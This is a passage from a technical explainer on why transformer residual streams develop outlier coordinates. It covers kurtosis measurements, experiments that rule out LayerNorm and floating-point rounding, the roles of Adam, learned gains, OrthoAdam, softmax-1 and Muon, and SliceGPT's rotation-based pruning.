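The fourth power gives the largest coordinates most of the weight. Doubling the vector multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 16, so the ratio doesn't change.

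If the axes are arbitrary, kurtosis should be about 3. The reasoning starts from a standard recipe for drawing a random direction, which is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and scale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because such a Gaussian vector has the same distribution in every rotated frame. A feature that points in a random direction therefore adds Gaussian numbers to the coordinates. The stream is a sum of many such features, and a sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has an average fourth power of 3σ⁴, and dividing by (σ²)² leaves 3. (For a finite width the expected value is very slightly lower, 2.995 at d = 1,280.)

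At the other extreme, suppose only one coordinate is non-zero, with value a. If we ignore the mean, which is only a/d, the numerator is a⁴/d and the denominator is a⁴/d², so the kurtosis is d. Subtracting the mean lowers this to about d − 2.

Real vectors fall between these extremes. For example, a vector with 1,279 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one coordinate equal to 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. A random rotation reduces the kurtosis to about 3 and the largest coordinate from 20 to about 4, without changing the vector's length.

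A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence that the axes differ from random ones, but a kurtosis of 3 is much weaker evidence that they don't. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the features themselves might have Gaussian values, in which case each coordinate could carry its own meaningful feature and the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most texts, and a quantity that is usually zero isn't Gaussian.

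A vector can have a kurtosis of 3 without pointing in a random direction. For example, its kurtosis is exactly 3 if two thirds of its coordinates are 0 and the rest are split equally between +1 and −1. Kurtosis also fails to detect a feature that has its own coordinate but takes only ordinary values there. It would not detect an effect like the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured for trained axes after setting aside the extreme ones.

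Later papers use different versions of the measure, so their numbers are not directly comparable. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) first compute each coordinate's root-mean-square over many tokens, then take the kurtosis of those d numbers without subtracting a mean. Their version ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large on average, to d, when one dominates. If every token has one huge coordinate but its position varies evenly from token to token, Anthropic's version gives about d, while theirs gives 1 because it responds only to persistently large coordinates.

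### Ruling out LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with a width of 1,280. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the number grew with depth.

That is many more than the six that Dettmers and colleagues found in a much larger model, but the criterion here is much looser, since one token out of 131,072 is enough to meet it. Some of the growth with depth might only reflect the residual stream vector getting longer as blocks add to it. Elhage and colleagues checked that a threshold of 6 picks out the extreme values in their model and that other thresholds give similar results.

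Kurtosis, which does not depend on scale, led to the same conclusion. It was far above 3 across the layers, but applying one fixed random rotation to the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails are specific to the model's own axes.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the residual stream's alignment with particular axes. Its axis-dependent parts can be folded into the weights of a finished model, but its gains might still cause this alignment during training.

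To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a modified layer that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale α for the whole vector:

Norm(x) = α · x / RMS(x)

This layer is equivariant to rotation both during and after training. The model trained with it performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails at least as heavy. Bobby He and colleagues later repeated the comparison in 130-million-parameter models and also tested removing the learned scale altogether. Outliers appeared with every normalization layer they tried, and the pre-norm model without a gain had the highest kurtosis. Pre-norm models therefore develop outliers without learned gains, whatever effect the gains have in BERT.

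Normalization does have something to do with outliers. A transformer block designed by He and colleagues omits the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, it scales down its output and normalizes only the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model built from these blocks matched the LayerNorm model's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis stayed below about 20. The LayerNorm model's kurtosis peaked higher in every layer they compared, more than 100 times higher in some.

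Qiu and colleagues got a similar result by replacing the normalization layers with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate separately. The largest value in the residual stream of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from about 6,000 to 73. The comparison is imperfect because the modified model trained stably only at about a ninth of the original's learning rate and ended with a worse loss, 2.216 against 1.964.

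One explanation for the outliers is that dividing by the root-mean-square ties the coordinates together. If one coordinate is huge, normalization shrinks all the others, so a model can use a large value to control the scale of everything else. That could explain why the stream has a large component in some direction, but not why that direction is an axis, because RMSNorm shrinks the rest of the vector by the same amount whichever way the large component points. Models with gain-free RMSNorm have many outliers even though it treats all directions alike, and Dynamic Tanh nearly eliminated them even though it treats the axes specially.

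### Testing the floating-point hypothesis

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a small number can be lost when it is added to a large one. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. A large feature spread over all the coordinates may therefore degrade small features everywhere. Giving the large feature its own coordinate would protect the other coordinates, and training might favour models that do this.

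Elhage and colleagues first took the trained model with the modified normalization layer and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. In exact arithmetic this would not change the outputs, so any change in the loss comes from rounding. The original loss was about 3.02 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 20. Rotation increased the loss on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

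Rounding could still matter during training, when the gradients also span many orders of magnitude. To test this, Anthropic trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every read from the stream applies the same rotation R, and every write applies its inverse Rᵀ. In the independent-rotations model, each read and each write has its own random rotation. Neither change affects which functions the model can represent, because the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the rotations.

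| Model | Kurtosis along the stream's own axes | Kurtosis along the axes the blocks use | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same axes | baseline |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | far above 3 | about the same |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers | about the same |

A little algebra shows what the shared rotation changes. Let x be the stream and y = Rx the vector that the blocks receive. A block computes f(Norm(y)) and adds Rᵀf(Norm(y)) to x. Multiplying both sides of the update by R gives

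y_new = y + f(Norm(y))

This is the ordinary pre-norm equation, so in exact arithmetic the shared-rotation model is an ordinary model that stores its stream in rotated form. The only difference is that additions to the stream, and their rounding, happen along different axes. The outliers lie along the axes of y, which are those of the weight matrices. If the rounding caused them, they would lie along the axes of x.

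This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as Nanda and Silverstein framed it, but it does not rule out a version based on the matrix multiplications inside the blocks, which also involve rounding and use the axes of y.

The independent-rotations model makes that version of the floating-point hypothesis less plausible. No two of its blocks share a set of axes, so what one block writes to a single coordinate reaches the next block as a random mixture of all the coordinates. If common axes helped the model cope with limited precision, removing them should have raised the loss, but the loss was about the same. Elhage and colleagues call this moderate evidence on its own, and they describe their overall case against the floating-point hypothesis as strong but not airtight.

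The same model shows that outliers depend on many blocks sharing the same axes. The slight excess in the early layers suggests that a single block can produce some alignment, but most of it disappears once the axes differ. This is unsurprising given how vectors add. If 20 blocks each add a vector of length 1 along the same axis, the total is 20 in one coordinate, whereas vectors along 20 unrelated directions have a total length of only about 4.5, spread over all the coordinates.

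These results do not contradict the damage that Dettmers and colleagues caused by zeroing a few coordinates, because a rotation moves the information in those coordinates without deleting it. A trained model can depend heavily on a large component of its residual stream whether or not that component lies on an axis.

### Why suspicion fell on Adam

Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, and each coordinate of y corresponds to one row in every writing matrix and one column in every reading matrix. The outliers followed the weights' axes in the shared-rotation model and mostly vanished when the blocks had no axes in common, as expected if Adam causes the alignment.

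Any cause other than Adam that acts along the weights' axes during training would produce the same results. The experiments narrow down where and when the alignment arises, but they do not vary the optimizer, so the evidence that Adam is responsible comes from ruling out alternatives. Elhage and colleagues call Adam the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation they know of, allow that some unidentified mechanism may contribute, and mention follow-up experiments that they decided not to run.

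Weight decay does not favor particular axes, because it shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, which commutes with any rotation. Dropout could favor them in models that apply it to the residual stream, because it sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training and so depends on the axes.

McClendon and colleagues have since found more specific evidence that Adam is involved. In Pythia-410m, they compared how fast weight decay shrinks the weights that write to the large coordinates with how fast the gradients grow them. The fractional growth rate from the raw gradients was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, the rate was above 0.01 for the large coordinates but still near zero for random ones. Adam's scaling therefore seems to keep the outliers from decaying in this model. The comparison doesn't show what would happen under another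 optimizer, because anyone training without Adam would probably choose a different decay coefficient too.

The direct test is to change the optimizer and see whether the outliers remain. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that they disappear when a small model is trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports nearly the same result when Adam scales its updates in a rotated basis.

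## Changing the optimizer: SGD, Adam and rotated Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. If we rotate the weights, the gradient rotates with them, so SGD, unlike Adam, takes the same step in every basis. Adam is one cause of the outliers, and the separate gains in the normalization layers are another.

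### Adam's step in two bases

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It corrects both for having started at zero, and then subtracts

η · m / (√v + ε)

from the weight, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. At the first step m is the gradient and v is its square, so if we ignore ε, the fraction is +1 or −1 for every weight.

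Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). SGD's step is proportional to (3, 4), and Adam's is proportional to (1, 1). In the basis of the earlier 2-by-2 rotation, R = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the gradient is (4.95, −0.71). SGD's step is proportional to this vector, so rotating it back gives the same step as before. Adam's step is now proportional to (1, −1), which rotates back to (0, 1.41), so it changes only the second weight. Its direction is 37 degrees away from the gradient, compared with 8 degrees in the original basis.

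Singh notes that Adam is invariant only to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Reordering commutes with squaring each gradient entry, and squaring removes the signs.

SGD should not favor any coordinate axis of the residual stream in a model whose normalization layers are RMSNorm with a single gain or none, and whose initial weights are independent Gaussian draws of equal variance within each matrix. Rotating the stream by R turns the gradient G of a writing matrix into RG, and that of a reading matrix into GRᵀ. An SGD step therefore turns a rotated copy of the model into a rotated copy of the updated model, and the two stay equivalent throughout training, even with momentum and weight decay. Since the rotated starting point was as likely as the original, the rotated final model is too. The stream vector for any given token is then equally likely to point in any direction,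 so its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. A large component may still develop, but it is very unlikely to lie along an axis.

### What happens under SGD

One small test of this prediction used a transformer with 12 million parameters and TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 during training with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the Adam run took less than 15 minutes on one GPU. The extra steps can't explain SGD's lower kurtosis, since the Adam model's kurtosis rose as training went on.

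*From Attention to Activation*, by Kaul, Ma and colleagues, makes a broader comparison using a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The runs below all use a single gain per normalization layer and a modified attention function called softmax-1, explained later. The optimizer RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient. OrthoAdam is the paper's own variant of Adam.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
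|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. SGD with momentum reaches a better perplexity than Adam, and its kurtosis is still only 5.0, so poor training does not explain the low kurtosis. The run without momentum could not show this alone, because its perplexity is much worse than Adam's. The RMSProp run suggests that the division by √v causes the high kurtosis, because RMSProp has high kurtosis without averaging the gradient, while SGD with momentum averages the gradient and has low kurtosis.

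### OrthoAdam step by step

SGD is too slow for training large language models. Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimizer with Adam's speed that wouldn't favor the model's own axes, so they let Adam work in a random basis. For each parameter array in the model, they draw a random orthogonal matrix Q and keep it fixed. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
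3. Update the averages m and v using ḡ and its entrywise square.
4. Compute Adam's step s̄ = m / (√v + ε) in the rotated basis.
5. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

Only the optimizer's calculations use the rotated basis, while the model's weights, residual stream and outputs all stay in the ordinary basis. With the gradient (3, 4) and the earlier R as Q, this procedure gives the step (0, 1.41) from the example above.

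OrthoAdam still has a preferred basis for each array, but a random one that has nothing to do with the stream's axes. Rotating the stream by R has the same effect as replacing Q by another matrix that was equally likely to be drawn. The argument for SGD therefore carries over, and in a model with single gains the kurtosis should again be about 3. (This assumes a fully random Q, which nobody could use for a large weight matrix. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, so Q would have more than 5 trillion. Any practical version needs a cheaper kind of rotation.)

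In the 130-million-parameter comparison, the kurtosis was indeed 3.0, and the perplexity was within 0.2 of that with Adam. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam with single gains and softmax-1 also gave an average kurtosis of 3.0 for all tokens after the first, compared with 351.9 for a model with Adam and ordinary softmax. The perplexity was about the same.

Kurtosis can be low even if the large component is still there, pointing somewhere between the axes. If we spread a value of 432 from one coordinate over 768 coordinates in a random direction, the typical coordinate gets about 16 and the largest about 50. The largest activation with OrthoAdam was 43.5, so that model may well have a component as long as the Adam model's. With SGD the largest activations were only 13 to 18, which suggests that the vectors themselves were shorter.

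Kaul and colleagues conjecture that outlier coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text, partly because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. The optimizer does seem to determine which coordinates become outliers, but the claim that they hold nothing meaningful is less convincing. A component can be important without varying much, and zeroing the outliers severely damages Adam-trained models.

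### Separate gains are a second cause

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when each normalization layer had a single gain. The next table compares kurtosis for different normalization layers in the same 130-million-parameter GPT-2, always with softmax-1.

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, single gain | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 |
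| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |

This result is consistent with the 2023 experiment, which suggested that LayerNorm was not to blame. In that experiment, Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and the outliers remained. Outliers also remained when Kaul and colleagues kept the separate gains but stopped Adam from favoring the stream's axes. They disappeared only when both the gains and Adam's bias toward those axes were removed. Either cause is enough to produce outliers, so removing only one can't rule it out as a cause, and the 2023 experiment doesn't show that separate gains are harmless without Adam.

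Folding removes the gains only after training. During training, rotating the residual stream generally turns unequal gains into a matrix that mixes coordinates, so the proof that SGD and OrthoAdam treat all directions alike doesn't apply to models with learned gains.

The gains could also plausibly make a coordinate grow. The gradient for the weights that read coordinate i is proportional to its gain gᵢ, and the gradient for gᵢ depends on those weights, so a small early lead could reinforce itself. The ablation doesn't test this mechanism. Although 380.9 is higher than 230.4, these are single runs of 40,000 steps, so they don't show that OrthoAdam makes separate gains worse. The SGD runs all had a single gain, so they don't show whether separate gains produce outliers under SGD too.

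A learned scale in a different place can have the opposite effect on the activations. Qiu and colleagues added one scale per coordinate before the division in RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x)

If the model benefits from a large value that shrinks all the others, a large entry in λ can now produce that value inside the normalization layer, so the stream doesn't have to carry it. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, the persistently large coordinates disappeared from the stream, and the highest peak fell from 1,960 to 988.

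However, this moves the dependence on particular axes from the activations into the weights. The division now depends on the length of λ ⊙ x, which changes when we rotate x. No neighbouring matrix can absorb λ, because the other layers read the same stream with different scales. The model has milder outliers, but we can't rotate its residual stream and adjust its weights to get exactly the same outputs.

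### Softmax-1 and the first token

OrthoAdam with a single gain but ordinary softmax gave a kurtosis of 323.0, so the attention function also affects kurtosis. With ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even if no token is useful. When none is, heads tend to put most of their weight on the first token, the only one that every token can attend to. In a GPT-2 model trained with ordinary softmax, the first token received 46% of all attention.

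Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

If three tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/3. Softmax-1 gives each about 0.007, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream. The extra 1 in its denominator works like an additional token that always has a score of 0 and contributes nothing. With this change, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%.

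To check whether the first token dominated because of its visibility, Kaul and colleagues trained a model with ordinary softmax in which the first ten tokens could all attend to each other. The fifth token dominated instead.

In their longer runs, of 320,000 steps, they report the kurtosis of the first token separately from that of the other tokens. These runs again use 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with single gains.

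| Optimizer | Attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Softmax-1 alone brings the first token's kurtosis close to that of the other tokens but does not reduce theirs. OrthoAdam alone reduces the other tokens' kurtosis by a factor of seven but barely reduces the first token's. The first token's extreme values and the large coordinates on all tokens are therefore at least partly separate problems.

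Given these results, the single kurtosis figure in the shorter runs must describe mainly the first token, because one token out of hundreds would hardly affect an average over all positions. The 323.0 therefore doesn't mean that OrthoAdam fails on ordinary text when the attention function is unchanged.

The first token's kurtosis of 446.4 is still unexplained. Softmax acts on scores inside the attention block, and rotating the stream doesn't change those scores. With a single gain and a fully random Q, the kurtosis should be about 3 for every token, whichever softmax the model uses, so some dependence on the stream's axes must remain. The cause might be the rotation used in place of a fully random Q to save compute, or rounding errors in the very large first-token values, but the experiments don't identify it.

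The 2023 models with built-in rotations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream, averaged over many tokens. A kurtosis of 446 at one position out of 1,024 would have raised that average by only about 0.4.

The effects of OrthoAdam and softmax-1 are harder to separate in a second architecture, a 130-million-parameter Llama 2 model. OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect there. The kurtosis of the other tokens was 169.5, against 170.0 with Adam, and the largest activations were also nearly the same. Two different optimizers would not normally give such similar results, so that run may have been set up incorrectly. If the numbers are right, OrthoAdam depends on softmax-1 in this architecture, because the two together reduced the kurtosis to 6.9.

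### Which optimizers favor the axes

Singh gives a general criterion for whether an optimizer is equivariant, meaning that a rotated start leads to a rotated version of the same training run. Consider an update rule Φ that depends only on the current gradient matrix G. It is equivariant if rotating the gradient only rotates the update:

Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every orthogonal Q

An update rule Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every rotation Q exactly when it has the form Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of the gradient G, and a rotation from the right leaves them unchanged because GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. SGD is the case where H is a constant times the identity. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to each entry separately cannot satisfy this condition.

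There is a quicker test for many optimizers. We can often describe an optimizer as taking the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given step size, and optimizers differ in how they measure that size. If rotating a step doesn't change its measured size, the optimizer is equivariant. SGD uses ordinary length, which is 5 for both (3, 4) and its rotated version (4.95, −0.71). Adam's first step corresponds to measuring size by the largest entry, which the same rotation changes from 4 to 4.95.

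SGD passes the test with or without momentum. Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole, and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights also pass. Standard Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and sign-based SGD fail.

Singh tested this on pairs of two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two copies in each pair started out computing the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated together within each attention head, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD, they differed only by rounding error. With Muon, the copies drifted apart later in training, but no more than two copies that differed at the start by a tiny random perturbation.

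These rotations act on the short vectors inside a head, not on the residual stream, and Singh did not measure outliers. The same algebra applies to the stream, but a rotation there multiplies the gradient of a reading matrix from the right and that of a writing matrix from the left. A neutral optimizer therefore has to pass the test on both sides, as SGD, Muon and Shampoo do. A version of Adam with one shared scale per row passes only on the right, so it could still favor the stream's axes through the writing matrices.

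### Models trained with Muon

Muon is the most useful of these optimizers for testing the theory, because it is equivariant and fast enough for large models. It factors the averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. It then takes a step proportional to UVᵀ, which amounts to setting every non-zero singular value to 1. If the gradient is the single row (3, 4), the step is proportional to (0.6, 0.8), and Muon would take the same step if it worked in a rotated basis.

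Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one component at a time, in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Muon users usually keep Adam for the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the study also varied that choice.

| Hidden matrices | Embeddings | Gains | Extra projection | Excess kurtosis |
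|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | per coordinate | no | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | single | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | single | yes | 0.04 |

Muon in its usual form barely reduced the kurtosis. The models still had separate gains, and Adam still trained the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream. Using Muon for the embeddings too, while keeping the separate gains, brought a large improvement. Switching to a single gain instead reduced the kurtosis even more, to 66.69, and what remained was probably due to training the embeddings with Adam.

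The extra projection is a learned d × d matrix between the embedding and the stream, with another before the unembedding. If Adam makes some coordinate of an embedding very large, the projection can spread that value over all the stream's coordinates. After training, one can fold the projections into the neighbouring matrices, so the finished model has an ordinary architecture.

The theory predicts that using a single gain and Muon for every matrix would also give an excess kurtosis near 0, without a projection, but the study doesn't include that combination. In every version it does include, removing a source of axis dependence lowered the kurtosis. The study is a good independent check on the GPT-2 results, with a different optimizer and a model ten times as large.

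The model without outliers performed about as well as the Adam model, with a perplexity of 11.2 against 11.4 and an average score of 41.4 against 41.5 on ten benchmarks. Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and outliers still did not appear. Many of its attention heads still focused on the first token, but the large values in their queries and keys were spread over many coordinates instead of concentrated in a few, as in the Adam model. Heads can therefore put most of their attention weight on one token without any outliers along the coordinate axes.

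Other measurements of Muon are more mixed, partly because they don't all concern the residual stream or models trained from scratch. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared six optimizers in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation. Higher learning rates raised that ratio, so the optimizer isn't the only factor. McClendon and colleagues likewise cite Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), who found that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inevitable result of scale.

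*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as a model trained with Muon that had sudden jumps in its loss, linked to outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. This suggests that Muon doesn't reliably prevent outliers. It isn't clear evidence against the theory, which allows for large values and predicts only that they won't favor the stream's axes.

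Switching to Muon after pre-training doesn't help much either. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to fine-tune a vision model pre-trained with AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, and large outliers remained in the feed-forward layer they examined. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), language models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on only four of eight benchmarks.

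These results make sense because an equivariant optimizer has no tendency to align features with the axes or to undo an existing alignment. The residual stream therefore keeps traces of the optimizer that first trained the model.

### Does a rotated basis slow Adam down?

The rotated models in the 2023 experiments trained as well as the ordinary one, and OrthoAdam reached about the same perplexity as Adam. But Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains worse in a randomly rotated basis. They used essentially the same procedure as OrthoAdam, rotating the gradient before passing it to Adam and then rotating the step back. With this rotation, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) trained 16% more slowly and a small transformer image classifier trained 96% more slowly.

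The slowdowns of 16% and 96% come from rotating the entire list of weights together, so that each rotated coordinate mixes weights from every layer. Maes and colleagues also tried rotations that mix fewer weights.

| Experiment | Which weights the rotation mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues, global | all weights in the model | 16% slower for GPT-2 |
| Maes and colleagues, by layer | weights within one layer | less harm than a global rotation |
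| Maes and colleagues, by output | weights leading into the same neuron | no significant slowdown |
| Kaul and colleagues | weights within one parameter array | about the same final perplexity |
| Elhage and colleagues | weights that share a row of a reading matrix or a column of a writing matrix | about the same final loss |

A global rotation hurts Adam because it hides differences in gradient size that Adam relies on. Suppose half of a model's weights have gradients of about 1 and the other half of about 0.01. In the ordinary basis, Adam gives both groups steps of similar size. After a random rotation of all the weights together, the gradient in nearly every coordinate has a typical size of about 0.7, so Adam divides everything by roughly the same number and behaves much like SGD. Maes and colleagues found that after training with a global rotation, the values of v, Adam's running average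 of squared gradients, were much more alike than in the ordinary basis.

Rotating the residual stream mixes weights only within a matrix, and never all of them together. In a reading matrix, each row holds the weights that lead from the stream to one query, key, value or neuron, and the rotation mixes the weights within each row. This is a special case of rotation by output neuron, which caused no slowdown. In a writing matrix, the rotation mixes the weights leading out of each hidden neuron. Maes and colleagues found some slowdown when they applied this second type of rotation to every matrix in the model. But that included the reading matrices, where it mixes weights belonging to different hidden neurons. The architecture privileges the axes of those neurons, and rotating the stream leaves them unchanged.

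OrthoAdam's results are harder to reconcile with the slowdowns, because its rotations cover a whole parameter array and so resemble the rotation by layer. Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things, since a model that learns somewhat more slowly can still reach nearly the same perplexity after a long run. With ordinary softmax, there are signs of slightly worse performance. Perplexity was 23.1 with OrthoAdam and 22.9 with Adam in the 130-million-parameter models, and 32.4 and 31.9 in the 60-million-parameter models. With softmax-1, the differences were about 0.1 to 0.2.

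The ordinary basis isn't the best for Adam either. Maes and colleagues also computed a rotation from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient matrix and updated it every 200 steps. With this rotation, GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam. *ARO* builds an optimizer on this idea, choosing the rotation at each step from the gradient and the update rule. In models with up to 8 billion active parameters, AdamW needed about 1.3 times as many training steps as this optimizer to reach the same loss.

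Its analysis also describes several existing optimizers as rotated versions of simpler ones. For example, SOAP is roughly Adam in the basis of the eigenvectors of GGᵀ. For a writing matrix, these eigenvectors rotate with the stream, so SOAP, unlike plain Adam, doesn't favor the stream's own axes. The eigenvectors have no fixed order or sign, but reordering them or flipping their signs doesn't change Adam's update.

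## SliceGPT: deleting dimensions after a rotation

A trained model computes the same function in any rotated basis, and SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses this to make models narrower. It rotates the residual stream so that the last coordinates are nearly always small, then deletes those coordinates and every row and column of weights attached to them. Deleting a quarter of the width raised Llama-2 70B's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 3.32 to 4.60.

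SliceGPT produces smaller, dense weight matrices. Many other pruning methods set scattered weights to zero, which leaves the matrices the same size, so the model runs faster only on hardware that can skip the zeros.

### Finding the directions to delete

SliceGPT chooses its rotation by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that hold the most squared length in a set of vectors. It starts from the matrix

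C = Σ x xᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens of some sample text, called the calibration set. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀCu is the total squared length along u. The eigenvectors of C, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are the principal components. If we keep the first d − k of them, we lose less squared length than with any other choice of d − k directions. (Textbook PCA subtracts the mean vector first. SliceGPT doesn't.)

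Suppose the calibration set consists of the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4). Then C is [[25, 24], [24, 25]], with eigenvalues 49 and 1. Its eigenvectors are the rows of the 2-by-2 rotation used in earlier examples. The rotated vectors are (4.95, 0.71) and (4.95, −0.71), so deleting the second coordinate removes 1 of the 50 units of total squared length. In the original basis, each coordinate accounts for 25 units, so deleting either one would remove half.

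The whole procedure goes block by block:

1. Fold the gains, and any mean subtraction, into the weights, so that only plain RMSNorm remains.
2. Run the calibration text through the model and collect the vectors that leave the block's normalization layer.
3. Compute C and use its sorted eigenvectors as the rows of a rotation R.
4. Fold R into the matrices on either side.
5. Delete the last k coordinates. Reading matrices and the unembedding lose k columns, while writing matrices and the embedding lose k rows.
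6. Pass the calibration text on through the shortened model and repeat for the next block.

Because the vectors in step 2 are normalized, every token counts equally in C. If C were computed from the raw stream, a token whose vector is 100 times as long as the others would count 10,000 times as much. Some models have such a token at the start of every text.

Each matrix shrinks only on the side connected to the residual stream, so the number of neurons and the size of the attention heads stay the same.

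The main experiments used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens for calibration, and computing the rotations for Llama-2 70B took about 3.5 hours on one H100 GPU. The eigenvectors need high numerical precision. With a smaller calibration set, using single instead of double precision for them raised the perplexity of the 70B model at 25% slicing from 4.89 to 7.01.

### The exact step and the lossy step

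Everything up to step 4 leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) checked this by applying SliceGPT's rotations without deleting anything. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 for Llama-2 7B and rose from 6.24 to 6.25 for Llama-3.1 8B.

Only step 5 loses information. In the example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) both become the single number 4.95, and later layers cannot recover the difference.

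The choice of basis alone makes the axes of the rotated but undeleted model look highly privileged by any measurement, which complicates attempts to read meaning into its coordinates. In every block, the first coordinate is typically large and the last is tiny.

### Why one rotation was not enough

Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation for the whole network, as in the invariance theorem. But they found that the vectors at different blocks were not aligned, so the weak directions differed from block to block. They therefore gave each block its own rotation.

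This has a price. Suppose the stream x arrives in the basis of block ℓ, as R_ℓ x, and the block's output is z in the original basis. The next block needs the sum in its own basis:

R_{ℓ+1}(x + z) = (R_{ℓ+1} R_ℓᵀ) R_ℓ x + R_{ℓ+1} z

The second term needs no extra matrix because R_{ℓ+1} can be folded into the writing matrix. The first term needs a new d × d matrix, R_{ℓ+1} R_ℓᵀ, on the residual path, or skip connection, which carries the stream past the block. That path has no weights to fold the matrix into, so the model has to store it and multiply by it for every token. Deleting k dimensions then shrinks this matrix to (d − k) × (d − k).

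"25% slicing" refers to the width, and the saving in parameters is smaller because the skip matrices add parameters. Llama-2 7B has 6.74 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and 64 blocks. Slicing 25% of the width removes 1.68 billion parameters, but the 64 skip matrices, each 3,072 × 3,072, add 0.60 billion. The net reduction is 16%, which agrees with the 16.04% that Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025) report in *ProcrustesGPT*.

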